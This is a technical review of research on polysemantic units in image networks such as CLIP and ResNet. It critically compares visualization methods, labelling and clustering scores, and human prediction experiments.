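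Emotions show the same pattern. English has many more words for emotions than CLIP has emotion units, so the researchers looked for small sets of units that best distinguish sentences such as "I am feeling jealous". They found that "jealous" combined a "success" unit with a "grumpy" unit, and "bored" combined a "relaxed" unit with the same "grumpy" unit. When they artificially increased the activation of the leading unit for each emotion on a blank image, the score for the corresponding word rose, so the units influence the output as expected. A picture of the grumpy unit would show a frown, which could be accurate, but nobody could learn from it that the unit helps represent both boredom and jealousy.

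Some units have facets with no apparent link, such as one that responds to both waste containers and necklaces. It belongs with 4e:55, which responds to cats and cars. Nobody has named a property or association that connects the two facets of either unit, but that is weak evidence that the units are polysemantic.

To estimate how common such cases are, Goh and colleagues classified a sample of 50 units. They judged 76% (38 units) interpretable, with a 95% confidence interval from 64% to 88%. Another 18% (9 units) were polysemantic with facets they could interpret, and they could not make sense of the remaining 6% (3 units). The usual formula gives a 95% interval of about 7% to 29% for the polysemantic share, so the sample provides only a rough estimate.

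The "interpretable" category does not separate topics from narrower features, so units like Trump and East Africa presumably count towards the 76%. The figure therefore estimates how many units a person can describe coherently. The share with a single narrow feature must be lower, and the study did not measure it. *CoE* (2025) scored a ResNet version of CLIP as more polysemantic than a ResNet trained on ImageNet, but it used ImageNet photographs for both, and these may represent CLIP's broader concepts poorly.

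### Steering a picture towards a theme

Units with facets as different as a face and a word are difficult to visualize, and the diversity term doesn't let a researcher choose which facets appear. Goh and colleagues therefore introduced faceted visualization, which steers the picture towards a theme such as faces, text or logos. It works as follows:

1. Collect images of the theme and a set of ordinary images. For faces, the researchers combined two public collections of portraits.
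2. Record the activations that both sets produce in one of the network's lower layers, and train a linear probe to tell them apart. A linear probe is a simple classifier that adds up the activations with a weight for each one. The weights form a vector $w$.
3. Optimize an image $x$ to maximize

$$f(g(x)) + w^{T}\bigl(g(x)\odot\nabla f(g(x))\bigr)$$

Here $g$ is the part of the network from the pixels to the lower layer, and $f$ is the part from there to the chosen unit. The first term, $f(g(x))$, is the unit's activation, as in ordinary feature visualization. In the second term, the gradient $\nabla f(g(x))$ measures how much a small increase in each lower-layer activation would raise the unit's activation. Multiplying $g(x)$ by this gradient entry by entry ($\odot$) estimates how much each lower-layer activation contributes to the unit's activation. Multiplying by $w^T$ then sums these contributions,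 weighting each by how typical it is of the theme.

A small example shows why the gradient matters. Suppose the lower layer has three activations, for parts of faces ($p$), strokes of letters ($l$) and the texture of paper ($t$), and the unit's activation is

$$f = 1.0\,p + 0.8\,l$$

If the image has room for only one of the three, so that $p + l + t \le 1$, ordinary optimization produces a face, since a face scores 1.0 and letters score 0.8. Steering it towards text changes the result. Letter strokes and paper are both typical of images with writing, so the probe's weights might be 0 for $p$ and 1 for both $l$ and $t$. The gradient is 1.0 for $p$, 0.8 for $l$ and 0 for $t$, so the second term is $0.8\,l$ and the whole objective is $p + 1.6\,l$. Optimization now produces letters, and paper adds nothing to the objective because its gradient is 0.

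A simpler objective would leave out the gradient and maximize $f(g(x)) + w^T g(x)$. In the example, this is $p + 1.8\,l + t$, which rewards the texture of paper as much as a face, although paper does not activate the unit. Goh and colleagues found that the version with the gradient gave far better pictures, which they believe is because it filters out parts of the theme irrelevant to the unit. They made the same change to the diversity term, comparing contributions to the unit instead of raw activations, and report dramatically better results. This change addresses the main weakness of the older diversity term, which could reward differences that the unit does not respond to.

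The filter also partly protects against inventing facets. If the unit in the example ignored letters, the gradient for $l$ would be 0, the second term would vanish and the picture would show a face again. In a real network the gradient changes with the image, so this protection is only approximate.

The method can still exaggerate a weak facet. If the unit's weight on letters were only 0.1 and the probe's weight on them were 10, the objective would be $p + 0.1\,l + 1.0\,l$, and letters would again have the larger weight. So a clear picture of writing is evidence that the unit responds to writing, but not that it responds strongly. The researcher also has to choose the themes in advance, so a facet that nobody thought of will not appear.

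Steering the visualizations of emotion units towards faces produced smiles, crying and wide-eyed shock. These pictures make the units quick to identify, but one picture is not enough even for a unit with a single subject. A happiness unit needs at least one picture of a face and another of words such as "joy".

### Units whose concepts share a spelling

Some of CLIP's polysemantic units respond to several concepts whose names look alike. Goh and colleagues found one that responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, and another that responds to actors and velociraptors. They call such units "conjoined", meaning that the concepts overlap superficially in one facet, here the written word, but otherwise differ.

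Neither explanation considered for 4e:55, a shared property or unrelated facets, fully fits a conjoined unit. Its concepts share a low-level feature, a string of letters, but that can't explain the facets that contain no writing.

Goh and colleagues suggest three possible causes:

- The overlap might be left over from early in training, when the network could not yet tell the words apart.
- The words might still be hard to distinguish in some conditions, such as very large type.
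- Putting such concepts together might make it easier to fit many features into few units, as the superposition hypothesis proposes.

They also warn that the whole pattern may be coincidence. Each concept has many facets, so two concepts picked at random can resemble each other in many ways, and a person looking for a link will often find one.

These explanations make different predictions. If the overlap is left over from training, earlier checkpoints of the same network should respond more similarly to "Philip" and "Philadelphia". If it reflects a continuing difficulty, it should depend on the size and clarity of the type. To test for coincidence, researchers could list the concepts of many polysemantic units, shuffle them into random groups, and check whether the real groups share more letters than the shuffled ones. The article reports none of these tests, and it names too few examples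 for the last one.

Two other observations make a role for spelling plausible. CLIP has typographic units in the same layer, such as a detector for the ending "-ing" whose response to a string seems to depend on how many letters would have to change to produce "-ing". *From What to How* (Dreyer, Hufe and Berend, 2025) also reports hundreds of components with unexpected meanings in transformer versions of CLIP, many of them connected with compound nouns, visual typography and words that have several meanings.

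In *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, Ait Hou and Hwa (2026) compared sentence pairs that used the same word in different senses, such as a financial bank and a river bank, with pairs that expressed the same sense in different words. In all nine language models they tested, sharing the word produced more similar activations. They conclude that some units that look polysemantic instead detect a word form. Correcting for this in GPT-2 reclassified 6.5% to 10.4% of the units that a standard score had flagged as polysemantic.

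A detector for the letters "Phil" would be a similar case in CLIP, and it would count as one feature. But this would explain only the text facet. If the Philadelphia unit also responds to photographs of the city and to scenes from the Philippines, the shared letters may explain how it came to combine the two concepts, but it would still be polysemantic.

### What a unit contributes to CLIP's output

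Text facets can have large effects on the output. When Goh and colleagues wrote "trash" over ImageNet photographs, covering under 8% of the pixels, a classifier built on CLIP's units labelled 95.4% of the photographs as waste containers. With "meow", it labelled 46.5% as Siamese cats. They found these words by looking for units sensitive to text, but each word also activates many other units.

Later studies examined what a single unit adds to CLIP's final image vector, which is directly comparable to the vectors of words. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (Bu and Gandelsman, 2025) returned to the last convolutional layer, this time in a larger ResNet version. Its units affect the output through a set of attention heads. Each head takes its own weighted average over the positions in the image and converts the result into part of the output vector, so a unit's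 contribution is the sum of what passes through all the heads.

If a unit had one fixed meaning for the output, its contribution would lie along the same direction for every image and vary only in size. Bu and Gandelsman tested this by replacing every unit's contribution with its best approximation along a single direction. Accuracy on ImageNet fell from 70.7% to 66.9%, and using four directions per unit raised it only to 70.0%. When they treated each pair of a unit and an attention head separately, one direction per pair kept accuracy at 70.7%.

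In this network, a unit can represent somewhat different things depending on the head. Unit 624 contributes most on images of butterflies, while its combination with head 21 contributes most on images of clothing with butterflies on it. The clothing images are a narrower version of the same concept, so the extra directions do not show that the unit is polysemantic. A combination with one direction is not necessarily monosemantic either, since Bu and Gandelsman found unrelated images among those with the largest contributions, including for unit 624 with head 21.

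A unit's influence is harder to isolate in a transformer version of CLIP. *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2024) found that the hidden units in the feed-forward layers have almost no direct effect on the output, and that when some are removed, other units compensate. The paper therefore measures a "second-order effect", the part of a unit's influence that passes through the attention heads of later layers and from there straight to the output. For each unit, this effect was significant on fewer than 2% of images.

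Approximating each unit's effect with one direction left ImageNet accuracy almost unchanged. In one layer, however, that direction accounted for only 48.2% of the variation in the effect, so the approximation keeps what matters for classifying ImageNet photographs but loses much of the other information.

Gandelsman and colleagues then expressed each direction as a weighted sum of the vectors of up to 128 words or descriptions. For unit 2914, the leading words were "motorhome", "yacht", "cirrus" and "cabriolet", and its strongest images included both cars and boats. They cite this as polysemantic behaviour. But when they used full descriptions instead of words, the list for the same unit included a stretch limousine, a pinstriped suit and a celebrity endorsing a brand. Most of these would fit a topic such as luxury, though the list also included the folds in a bullmastiff's neck, which would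 not. As with the Trump unit, it is unclear whether this unit holds one concept or several, and a list of words is no better than a set of pictures for deciding.

They also used overlapping concepts to cause classification errors. For pairs of classes such as dog and deer, they took the 100 most relevant units, found words that these units connected with the wrong class, and generated images of the right class that included the things those words named. On average, the classifier labeled 22.7 of 100 generated dog images "deer", compared with 0.3 when they chose the units at random. The averages for the other four pairs were between 5.3 and 8.0. This is good evidence that units mix concepts in ways that affect the output, but the test used 100 units at a time, so it does not confirm the list of concepts for any one unit.

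### Transformer versions and models that generate text

Transformer versions of CLIP also contain abstract units. Ghiasi and colleagues visualized one that responds to many scenes connected with music and another for death. But the units in these versions are not all alike. In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025), even the best raw coordinates of the residual stream scored 0.01 for monosemanticity, on a scale up to 1. Those coordinates do not come straight after an activation function, so the result is little evidence about the hidden units or the channels that Goh and colleagues studied. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), human annotators also found learned features consistently easier to interpret than raw units.

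In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) traced how writing in an image affects the output of these versions of CLIP. They trained probes to predict either the object in an image or a misleading word written on it, from the vector that CLIP uses to compute its output. Information about the object built up gradually from layer to layer. Information about the word appeared abruptly in the second half of the network. Attention heads added this information, while the feed-forward layers tended to reduce it. Switching off a set of heads, at most about a tenth of the total, improved accuracy on images with misleading words by up to 31%, depending on the model and the dataset. On ordinary images, accuracy mostly stayed within 1% of the original, and the largest loss was 1.74%. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) separates heads that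 process words from heads that process the scene, without labelled images.

The response to writing could be removed with little damage to object recognition, which suggests that the two depend on largely separate components through much of the network. Some units could still join a word with a picture, since a multimodal unit in a ResNet must also combine inputs from separate letter and shape detectors. But neither study looked for such units, so the evidence for them remains stronger in the ResNet versions of CLIP.

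"Multimodal neuron" has since gained a second meaning. In models that take an image and generate text about it, the term refers to a unit in the language model that responds both to parts of the image and to words in the accompanying text, which the model receives as text rather than pixels. In *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*, Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023) found units that turn image content into related words even in a language model trained only on text. Switching off up to 6,400 of the most influential units reduced the probability of the relevant word in a caption by 80% on average, while switching off random units had little effect.

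Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, counted multimodal units in two vision-language models. They took the 50 samples that activated each unit most and called the unit clearly multimodal if more than 80% of those samples activated it through both the image and the text. This standard was met by 5.5% of the 352,256 units in LLaVA 1.5 and 3.5% of the units in InternVL 2.5. The units usually responded to the same concept in images and text. For example, one responded to both pictures of doughnuts and the word "doughnut".

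A unit can respond to matching images and text and still be polysemantic. Xu and colleagues classify a multimodal unit that responds to doughnuts and carrots as polysemantic, and one that responds to airplanes and airports as monosemantic. They acknowledge that airplanes and airports could count as two concepts or as the single concept of aviation. Doughnuts and carrots could likewise count as the single concept of food, so the classification depends on how broad a single concept can be.

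## Counting polysemantic units with labels, clusters and indices

Inspecting units one at a time is slow, and the results depend on who does it. Researchers have therefore looked for rules they can apply uniformly to every unit in a layer. These rules differ so much that 31% of units counted as polysemantic in one study and about 85% in another study of the same kind of layer.

### Labelling a unit by overlap

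An early and influential procedure came from Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*. They merged several image collections into one, called Broden, with labels for almost 1,200 visual concepts, from colours and textures to objects and scenes. Most of the labels mark exactly which pixels show the concept. The procedure has five steps:

1. Pass every image through the network and record the unit's activation at each position.
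2. Find the threshold that only 0.5% of those activations exceed.
3. Enlarge each activation map to the size of the labelled image and mark the region $M$ above the threshold.
4. For each concept, compare $M$ with the labelled region $L$ across the whole collection, using the intersection over union:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\sum |M \cap L|}{\sum |M \cup L|}$$

5. Give the unit the label with the highest score, and count it as a detector if that score is above 0.04.

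A score of 1 means that the two regions match perfectly, and 0 means that they never overlap.

Suppose a unit's marked regions cover 1,000 pixels, 600 of them on cats and 400 on cars. The collection has 5,000 pixels labelled "cat" and 3,500 labelled "car". The scores are

$$\text{cat: } \frac{600}{1000+5000-600} = 0.111 \qquad \text{car: } \frac{400}{1000+3500-400} = 0.098$$

Both labels pass the cut-off, but the procedure keeps only the first, so the unit counts as a cat detector. Bau and colleagues acknowledged that one unit might detect several concepts, but they kept only the top label because they wanted to count the different concepts a layer detects. They did not estimate how many units are polysemantic.

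Keeping every label above 0.04 would not give that estimate either. A pixel on a black cat's leg has the labels "cat", "leg" and "black", so a unit with a single feature could exceed the threshold for all three. A real second concept could also fall below it. If the collection had 12,000 pixels of cars, the car score in the example would drop to 0.032, although the unit's behaviour would be the same.

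Bau and colleagues checked their labels with paid online workers, who saw 15 image patches for each unit and judged whether a phrase described most of them. The workers accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of labels written by people for units with a clear interpretation in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early classifier. In the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%. Since a phrase had to fit only most of the patches, a unit with nine lamps and six unrelated objects could still pass as a lamp detector.

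*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticizes the cut-off of 0.04 as surprisingly low and notes that only a small fraction of units exceed it even in the best-scoring network. Scores are low partly because the marked region covers about 0.5% of all positions, so a concept that covers 10% of them cannot score much above 0.05, however reliably the unit responds to it.

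According to the same critique, overlap does not show what the network uses a unit for. Bau's group later addressed this by switching units off. Feucht and Bau report that removing a single "snow" unit from one scene classifier lowered its accuracy on ski resorts by 9–10%. The network evidently uses that unit to recognize snow, but it may also use it for something else.

### Joining labels into formulas

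Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, replaced the single label with a logical formula such as "water OR river, AND NOT blue". Their search starts with the best single labels, extends each with another label using AND, OR or NOT, keeps the ten formulas with the highest IoU, and repeats, up to a limit of ten labels per formula.

In the example above, "cat OR car" covers all 1,000 marked pixels and scores 1,000/8,500, or 0.118. This is higher than the 0.111 for "cat" alone, so the search reveals the second concept. But if the collection had 6,000 car pixels, the joint formula would score only 0.091, and the search would return "cat" alone. Whether the search reveals a second concept therefore depends partly on how common that concept is in the labelled images.

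Mu and Andreas applied the search to the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained to recognize scenes. Formulas of up to ten labels raised the average IoU from 0.059 to 0.099, which leaves much of the units' behaviour unexplained. The formulas also corrected some labels. The best single label for unit 106 was "bullring", but its formula included pitches, tennis courts, baseball fields and other sports grounds, while excluding football fields. The single label was too narrow, but the unit isn't polysemantic.

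The search does not test whether the labels in a formula are related, so Mu and Andreas inspected a random sample of 128 units and their formulas by hand. They judged 40 units (31%) polysemantic because they responded to at least some unrelated concepts. The 95% confidence interval for this share is about 23% to 39%.

The other 88 units included 28 whose labels look unrelated as words but whose images share a visual property. For example, the unit with the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" appeared to detect vertical rails, for which the collection has no label. Someone who read only the formulas might have called these 28 units polysemantic too, raising the share to 68 of 128, or 53%.

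These results all concern the highest 0.5% of activations. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) used much the same set-up in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, but they divided each unit's non-zero activations into five bands, from weakest to strongest, and searched for a formula for each band. They inspected 128 units by hand and counted a unit as polysemantic if the formulas for its bands were not all related. About 85% were polysemantic by this rule. One unit responded to windmills, closets and amusement parks in different bands.

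The weakest bands should be interpreted with caution because, in 93% of the units, the lowest band had a generic formula such as "black OR blue OR grey". The search returned the same kind of formula for untrained networks, so it produces them when activations carry no particular meaning. Only about 7% of units had a specific formula in the lowest band, yet the inspectors judged 15% to be non-polysemantic, so they presumably overlooked a generic formula in some units. La Rosa and colleagues call the judgement subjective and offer the numbers only as an indication.

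Which share is more useful depends on the purpose. The 31% is closer to what a list of top images would show, while the 85% includes weak responses that may or may not matter to later layers. The study of curve detectors weighted responses by their size, but neither of these shares does.

### Clustering the images themselves

Later methods look for a unit's facets without a fixed list of labels. They collect images that activate the unit, convert each into a vector with a separate model such as CLIP, and look for groups among the vectors. This raises the problem of how many groups to look for.

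*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) always splits a unit's example images into two clusters, adds up the vectors in each, and defines polysemanticity as one minus the cosine similarity of the two sums. Two clusters of dog faces have similar sums and score near 0, while a cluster of cats and a cluster of cars score higher. In user studies with more than 200 participants, the SemanticLens measures of interpretability had correlations above 0.74 with people's judgements. The polysemanticity score is continuous, so the share of units counted as polysemantic would depend on the chosen threshold.

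*CoE* uses descriptions instead of clusters. For each channel, its researchers took 15 image patches and had GPT-4o, a model that accepts images and text, describe each patch with three short terms. A second language model merged terms with overlapping meanings. If $p_i$ is the share of term $i$ and $n$ is the number of different terms, the score is the normalized entropy

$$H = \frac{-\sum_i p_i \log p_i}{\log n}$$

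which is higher when the descriptions are spread evenly over many terms. Channels in a ResNet-152 had 13 different terms on average. This does not mean 13 features, because the terms include colours, materials and backgrounds. A channel for sharks may well produce "shark", "blue" and "water".

The score is also high for consistent channels. If a channel has fewer than 15 different terms, the method adds dummy terms, each with a count of one, to reach 15. If all 15 patches had the descriptions "shark", "blue" and "water", each of those terms would have a share of 15/57 and each of the 12 dummy terms 1/57, giving a score of about 0.70. The actual channels scored between 0.5 and 1, so a score of 0.7 does not indicate strong polysemanticity. When people compared 300 pairs of channels, they agreed with the score about which was more polysemantic 75% of the time, compared with the 50% expected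 from guessing.

### The Polysemanticity Index

The most elaborate of these scores is the Polysemanticity Index, from *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*. Its researchers studied the last two stages of a ResNet-50, called layer3 and layer4. For each channel, they took the 50 patches with the highest activations, converted them to vectors with CLIP, and divided them into two to five clusters, choosing the number that separated them best. They then calculated three quantities:

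- **Separation.** For each patch, let $a$ be its average distance to the other patches in its cluster and $b$ its average distance to the nearest other cluster. The silhouette score is $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$, so distances of 0.2 and 0.6 give 0.67. The quantity $S$ is the average over all patches.
- **Match with classes.** $Q$ measures how well the clusters line up with the class labels of the images that the patches came from.
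- **Nameability.** CLIP compares the average vector of each cluster with about 1,600 phrases. $D$ is the average gap between a cluster's best match and its second best, which is large when one phrase fits clearly better than the rest.

Any of these can be above zero by chance, so the researchers compared each with 20 randomized versions. They subtracted the randomized average, divided by the standard deviation, and converted the result to a number between 0 and 1, where 0.5 is chance. The index is the product of the three numbers. A unit at chance on all three has an index of $0.5^3$, or 0.125, and the index approaches 1 only when all three numbers do.

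The index was generally higher in layer4, where the median channel scored above three quarters of the channels in layer3. Most high-scoring channels in layer4 split into two or three clusters. In channel 1680, for example, 54% of the patches showed column-like structures and 46% showed foliage or similar textures. Channel 1721 responded consistently to dog faces and scored lower. The paper ranks channels without setting a cut-off, so it doesn't report what share of units are polysemantic.

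The paper describes the randomized comparison for $S$ as rotating all the patch vectors together. A rotation leaves every distance unchanged, so the clusters would be just as well separated afterwards, apart from small random differences in the clustering algorithm. The described procedure therefore can't explain the paper's report that $S$ perfectly distinguished real channels in layer4 from randomized ones.

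$D$ also fails to measure whether clusters differ from one another, because it compares phrases only within each cluster. Two clusters that both match "dog" could score as well as a cluster of dogs and a cluster of cars. Similarly, $Q$ is high when clusters match different classes, even if those classes are two breeds of dog. A high index is therefore evidence that a unit's top images fall into nameable groups, but not that the groups are unrelated.

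The researchers also ran a causal test on ten high-scoring channels in layer4. For each channel, they replaced the patch at the peak of an activating image with another patch and measured the change in activation at that position. A patch from the same cluster raised the activation by 0.15 on average, relative to the channel's usual range. Patches from the channel's other cluster or from an unrelated channel lowered it.

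The first result supports the clustering, because a patch chosen only for its cluster had the predicted effect. The second is harder to interpret because both clusters consist of patches that strongly activate the channel. If the channel responds to either feature, a patch from the other cluster should keep the activation high. Perhaps the channel responds more weakly to the second feature, or the surrounding image has to fit the patch. The test does not separate these possibilities, so it does not establish that the channel has two independent features.

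### Letting the number of clusters vary

Most of these methods limit in advance how many facets they can find. SemanticLens always uses two clusters, and the Polysemanticity Index allows up to five. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025), which describes units in language models, sorts 1,000 text excerpts per unit into five clusters. A preset number can split one feature across several clusters or merge several features into one cluster.

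*SPICE* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) introduces a newer clustering method that determines the number of clusters separately for each unit. The method does not rely on rules for tracing a unit's inputs that work for only one type of network, so the same procedure can compare polysemanticity in convolutional networks and transformers. Lee and colleagues use it to study how polysemanticity varies with depth and architecture, and how it forms through distinct computational pathways.

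The count of facets is more informative when it isn't preset, but any automatic rule still needs a threshold for how different two groups, such as left-facing and right-facing dog heads, must be to count as separate facets.

### Whether "unrelated" can be measured

Each of these methods relies on something outside the network under study to tell related things from unrelated ones. Network Dissection and the formulas rely on the list of labels. The vertical-rails unit seemed to mix three objects only because nobody had labelled rails. Network Dissection labelled another unit "crosswalk", while a person had described it as "horizontal lines". Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a unit scores poorly if its concept is missing from the collection.

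Clustering results depend on the model that produces the vectors. In the Polysemanticity Index study, recalculating $D$ for 200 channels with a different CLIP text encoder gave a ranking that had a correlation of only 0.21 with the original. A channel whose groups are clearly nameable with one model may be ambiguous with another. The number of patches also mattered, since rankings based on 40 patches had a correlation of about 0.42 with those based on 50.

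*Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings* (Foote, 2024) reduces this dependence by using the network's weights. For each input, Foote multiplies every incoming activation by the unit's weight for it, without adding up the results. Two inputs then count as similar if they activate the unit through the same incoming activations. In GPT-2 small, a language model, this gave tighter and better separated clusters than the incoming activations alone. It also revealed a unit with a second behaviour, outnumbered almost 50 to 1 by its main one. But like *DUNE*, the method groups responses by their causes, and a single concept can have several causes.

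The most basic of these dependencies is on human categories. *Understanding AI from the Inside* argues that a network's concepts need not have a natural human description, and describes polysemantic units as responding to concepts that appear unrelated to humans. Some polysemanticity may therefore be an artefact of our categories. A unit might respond to one coherent feature that people have no word for, so they would see only a list of objects.

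SemanticLens gives the example of a version of ResNet-50 that uses one mop-like feature to recognize both mops and Komondors, dogs with white, corded coats. A version with more extensive training has a feature specific to the dog. Someone sorting images by category would put Komondors and mops in different groups, even though both activate the first network's feature because they look alike.

The test that AISafety.info proposed for "sleekness" addresses this objection. If a unit responds to a shared property, other things with that property should activate it too. For the mop-like feature, those things might be a string curtain or a fringed rug. Without this test, the objection would apply to every case, because any two things have something in common.

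Inspectors found a common visual property in 28 (41%) of the 68 units in Mu and Andreas's sample whose labels might look unrelated. So labels can make a substantial number of units look polysemantic when they aren't. The inspectors saw no common property in the other 40 units, though they may have missed some. In any case, someone who sees a cat and a car in a unit's picture and can't name what they share doesn't know what else will activate the unit.

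### Why the figures can't be compared

The 50-unit sample from CLIP gave 18%, alongside the earlier figures of 31% and 85%. This does not show that CLIP's units are less often polysemantic than a scene classifier's, because Goh and colleagues counted a unit that responded to one broad topic as interpretable, and they judged images rather than formulas of labels. The networks, training data and range of activations also differed.

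Trends across layers, like shares of polysemantic units, are hard to compare between methods. *CoE* found that polysemanticity in a ResNet-152 peaked in the third stage and fell in the last. Measured with the Polysemanticity Index, a ResNet-50 had more polysemanticity in the last stage than in the third. The way the scores are calculated could explain the difference. The index gives higher scores to clusters that match nameable objects and image classes, which are more typical of late layers. *CoE*'s entropy score rises when descriptions vary, which may happen more often for textures and parts that appear in many kinds of scene.

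The two studies that compared networks of different sizes also disagree. *CoE* reports that polysemanticity rises with the number of layers. SemanticLens reports higher polysemanticity in the small ResNet-18 and attributes this to the network having too few units per layer. *CoE* averages over four stages of each network, while SemanticLens uses only the layer before the output.

The studies by Mu and Andreas and by La Rosa and colleagues come closest to a controlled comparison, because they inspected the same number of units in the same kind of layer, with similar labels. Much of the rise from 31% to 85% probably came from including weaker activations. But La Rosa and colleagues also used formulas of three labels instead of ten, and different people judged what was related, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the activation range.

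## Experiments on whether a visualization predicts a unit's behaviour

The counts of polysemantic units all depend on someone's judgement of what is unrelated, which prediction tests avoid. If a picture shows what a unit detects, a person who has studied the picture should be able to predict how the unit will respond to a new image. More than 2,000 people took such tests between 2020 and 2026.

### Choosing between two images

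The usual design is a two-alternative forced choice, in which a participant picks one of two options, so guessing is right half the time. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) first used it for the hidden units of InceptionV1. One side of the screen showed nine reference images that strongly activated a unit, and the other showed nine that activated it least. Two new photographs appeared between them, one from each extreme of the unit's range, and the participant had to pick the one that activated the unit more.

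The reference images were either synthetic pictures, made with the diversity term, or photographs from ImageNet. The researchers had meant the photographs as a simple baseline, but people did better with them. Ten people familiar with convolutional networks answered questions about 45 units. They were right 82% of the time with synthetic pictures, 92% with photographs, and close to chance with no reference images. In a second experiment, with 23 people and 80 units, the figures were 72% for synthetic pictures and 91% for photographs, and experts did no better than laypeople.

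The second experiment also included a condition with a single strongly activating image as the only reference, which is how articles often present a unit. Accuracy was about 65% with a synthetic image and 73% with a photograph. One image helped, but people still chose wrongly about a third of the time, even though the two test images came from opposite extremes of the unit's activation range.

The units that people found difficult often had varied reference images, as a polysemantic unit would. Others seemed to have a feature that matched no familiar concept, or one as small as an eye. For one unit in layer 4d, four of the ten participants were right with synthetic images and nine with photographs. For one unit in layer 5b, the result was reversed. Ten answers are too few to conclude much about a single unit. The researchers also say they were often surprised that people had found the right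 image.

Photographs have an advantage in this test because the test images are also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mainly want to explain how units behave on natural images. That is fair for most purposes, but it does not address the main argument for synthetic images, which is that they give causal evidence.

### Covering part of an image

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested whether visualizations help people understand what causes a unit to activate. They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a plain square covering part of it. They placed the square where it reduced the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Someone who knows which part of an image drives the unit should be able to pick the copy that still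 activates it more.

The experiment tested 323 online participants and two of the researchers on 18 units of InceptionV1. Each online participant saw either no reference images or one kind: synthetic pictures, photographs, a mixture of the two, or photographs blurred everywhere except at the most important spot. Accuracy was about 67% with synthetic pictures, 66% to 67% with the other kinds, and 60% with no references. Always choosing the copy in which the main object was less covered, regardless of the unit, was right 63% of the time.

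The two researchers who designed the task scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the online participants, so carelessness does not explain the low scores. Some trials were hard because the two copies activated the unit almost equally, and people tended to do better when the difference was larger. The squares also had sides 40% as long as the image's, so one square could hide several things at once. But these difficulties were the same for every kind of reference. If synthetic pictures had a special causal advantage, people should have done better with them than with photographs, and they did not.

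### Nine networks and harder test images

InceptionV1 is an old and fairly small network, so newer ones might have units that are easier to read. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, gave the first kind of test to more than 1,900 people, using 767 units from nine networks. The networks ranged from 6.8 million to 89 million parameters and from about 1 million to 400 million training images. They also differed in architecture and in whether they were trained to resist small malicious changes to an image.

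With photographs as references, people were right about 80% of the time for every network. They did no better on any of the newer networks than on InceptionV1, and slightly worse on the most recent designs. Photographs helped more than synthetic pictures for every network. Synthetic pictures were noticeably more helpful for the network trained to resist adversarial changes than for its ordinary counterpart, but still far less helpful than photographs.

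The researchers acknowledge that this approach assumes features line up with individual units. They take the better-than-chance scores as a sign that the assumption is not entirely misguided, but accept that the scores do not rule out other kinds of encoding. They are right to be cautious, because if a feature's direction lies close to one unit's axis without coinciding with it, the unit's top images will still show the feature and people will still pass the test.

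A harder version of the test, run on two of the networks, kept the same references but used test images from less extreme parts of each unit's activation range. At the 99th percentile of activations, accuracy dropped sharply with photographs as references and was close to chance with synthetic pictures. Accuracy with photographs fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles. Units that were easy to interpret with the most extreme test images did not reliably stay easy with less extreme ones.

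A hidden second facet could make the harder test unfair, since the references would then show one thing and the test images another. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel argued against this possibility because the units' activations had a single peak and tapered off smoothly. However, a smooth distribution can contain more than one kind of image. CLIP's East Africa unit has one, with flags at the highest activations and people at lower ones. The drop in accuracy might therefore come from fainter versions of the same feature or from different features, and the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

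### What a high score can and cannot show

High accuracy in a forced choice shows that the references and the strong test image share something visible to people that the weak test image lacks. A polysemantic unit can easily meet that condition.

Suppose a unit responds to cats with activations up to 10 and to cars with activations up to 8, and a collection of 50,000 photographs includes 200 photographs of cats that activate it above 8. Borowski and colleagues took their strongly activating photographs from roughly the top 110 of 50,000, so for this unit every reference and every strong test image would show a cat. A participant who decided that the unit detects cats would get every trial right without learning that it also responds to cars.

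Now suppose the strong test images come from everything above 6, and that 60% of those are cats and 40% are cars. If the participant is right on 95% of the cat trials and guesses on the car trials, the accuracy is

$$0.6 \times 0.95 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.77$$

The unit is the same in both cases, and only the choice of test images has changed.

Adding cars to the references would raise the score again, but the unit would still be polysemantic. With five cats and four cars on the screen, a participant can match a new cat to the cats and a new car to the cars. A high score is also not evidence that only this unit represents the feature, since any unit that represents part of it could score high too.

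Low accuracy is ambiguous too, because the unit might respond to several features or to one that people fail to notice, such as a faint texture.

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found that people can beat chance while knowing almost nothing about what activates the unit. They repeated trials from the nine-network study but replaced the strongly activating references with images from the middle of the unit's range, ranked 25,000th out of 50,000. Participants still chose correctly 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer. They probably worked by elimination, because the weakly activating references were still informative and people could reject the test image that resembled them.

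Measuring from these new baselines reverses the order of the two networks. ResNet-50 originally scored 83% and ViT-B/32 80%, but ResNet-50 gains 23 points over its baseline and ViT-B/32 gains between 26 and 27. For the cat-and-car unit, if elimination raised a participant's accuracy on the car trials from 50% to 60%, the overall score would be 81%, even though the references left out 40% of what strongly activates the unit.

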